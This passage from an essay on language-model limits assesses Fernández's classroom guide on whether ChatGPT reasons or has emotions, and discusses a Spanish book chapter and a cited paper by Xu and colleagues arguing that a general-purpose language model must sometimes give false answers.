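Fernández's denial that ChatGPT reasons logically is therefore wrong about current models, at least if reasoning means reaching valid conclusions through a series of steps. It was also too sweeping in 2023, because nothing in her otherwise sound account of training supported it. A mathematical proof could not settle whether she is right to deny that ChatGPT has emotions. She did expect her guide to become outdated quickly. She notes that ChatGPT's connection to the internet was announced while the chapter was in preparation, and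 asks pupils what the situation is when they read it.

Better reasoning won't necessarily remove every limit. Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Grandes modelos de lenguaje*, a Spanish book chapter on whether word prediction can lead to understanding, suggests that some failings may come from immature technology while others may be intrinsic and unavoidable. In a paper cited there, Xu and colleagues use the mathematics of computation to argue that a language model used for every kind of problem must sometimes give false answers, because no single program can learn every function that a computer could calculate. Their argument would apply equally to programs that don't predict words, and it doesn't estimate how often the errors occur.
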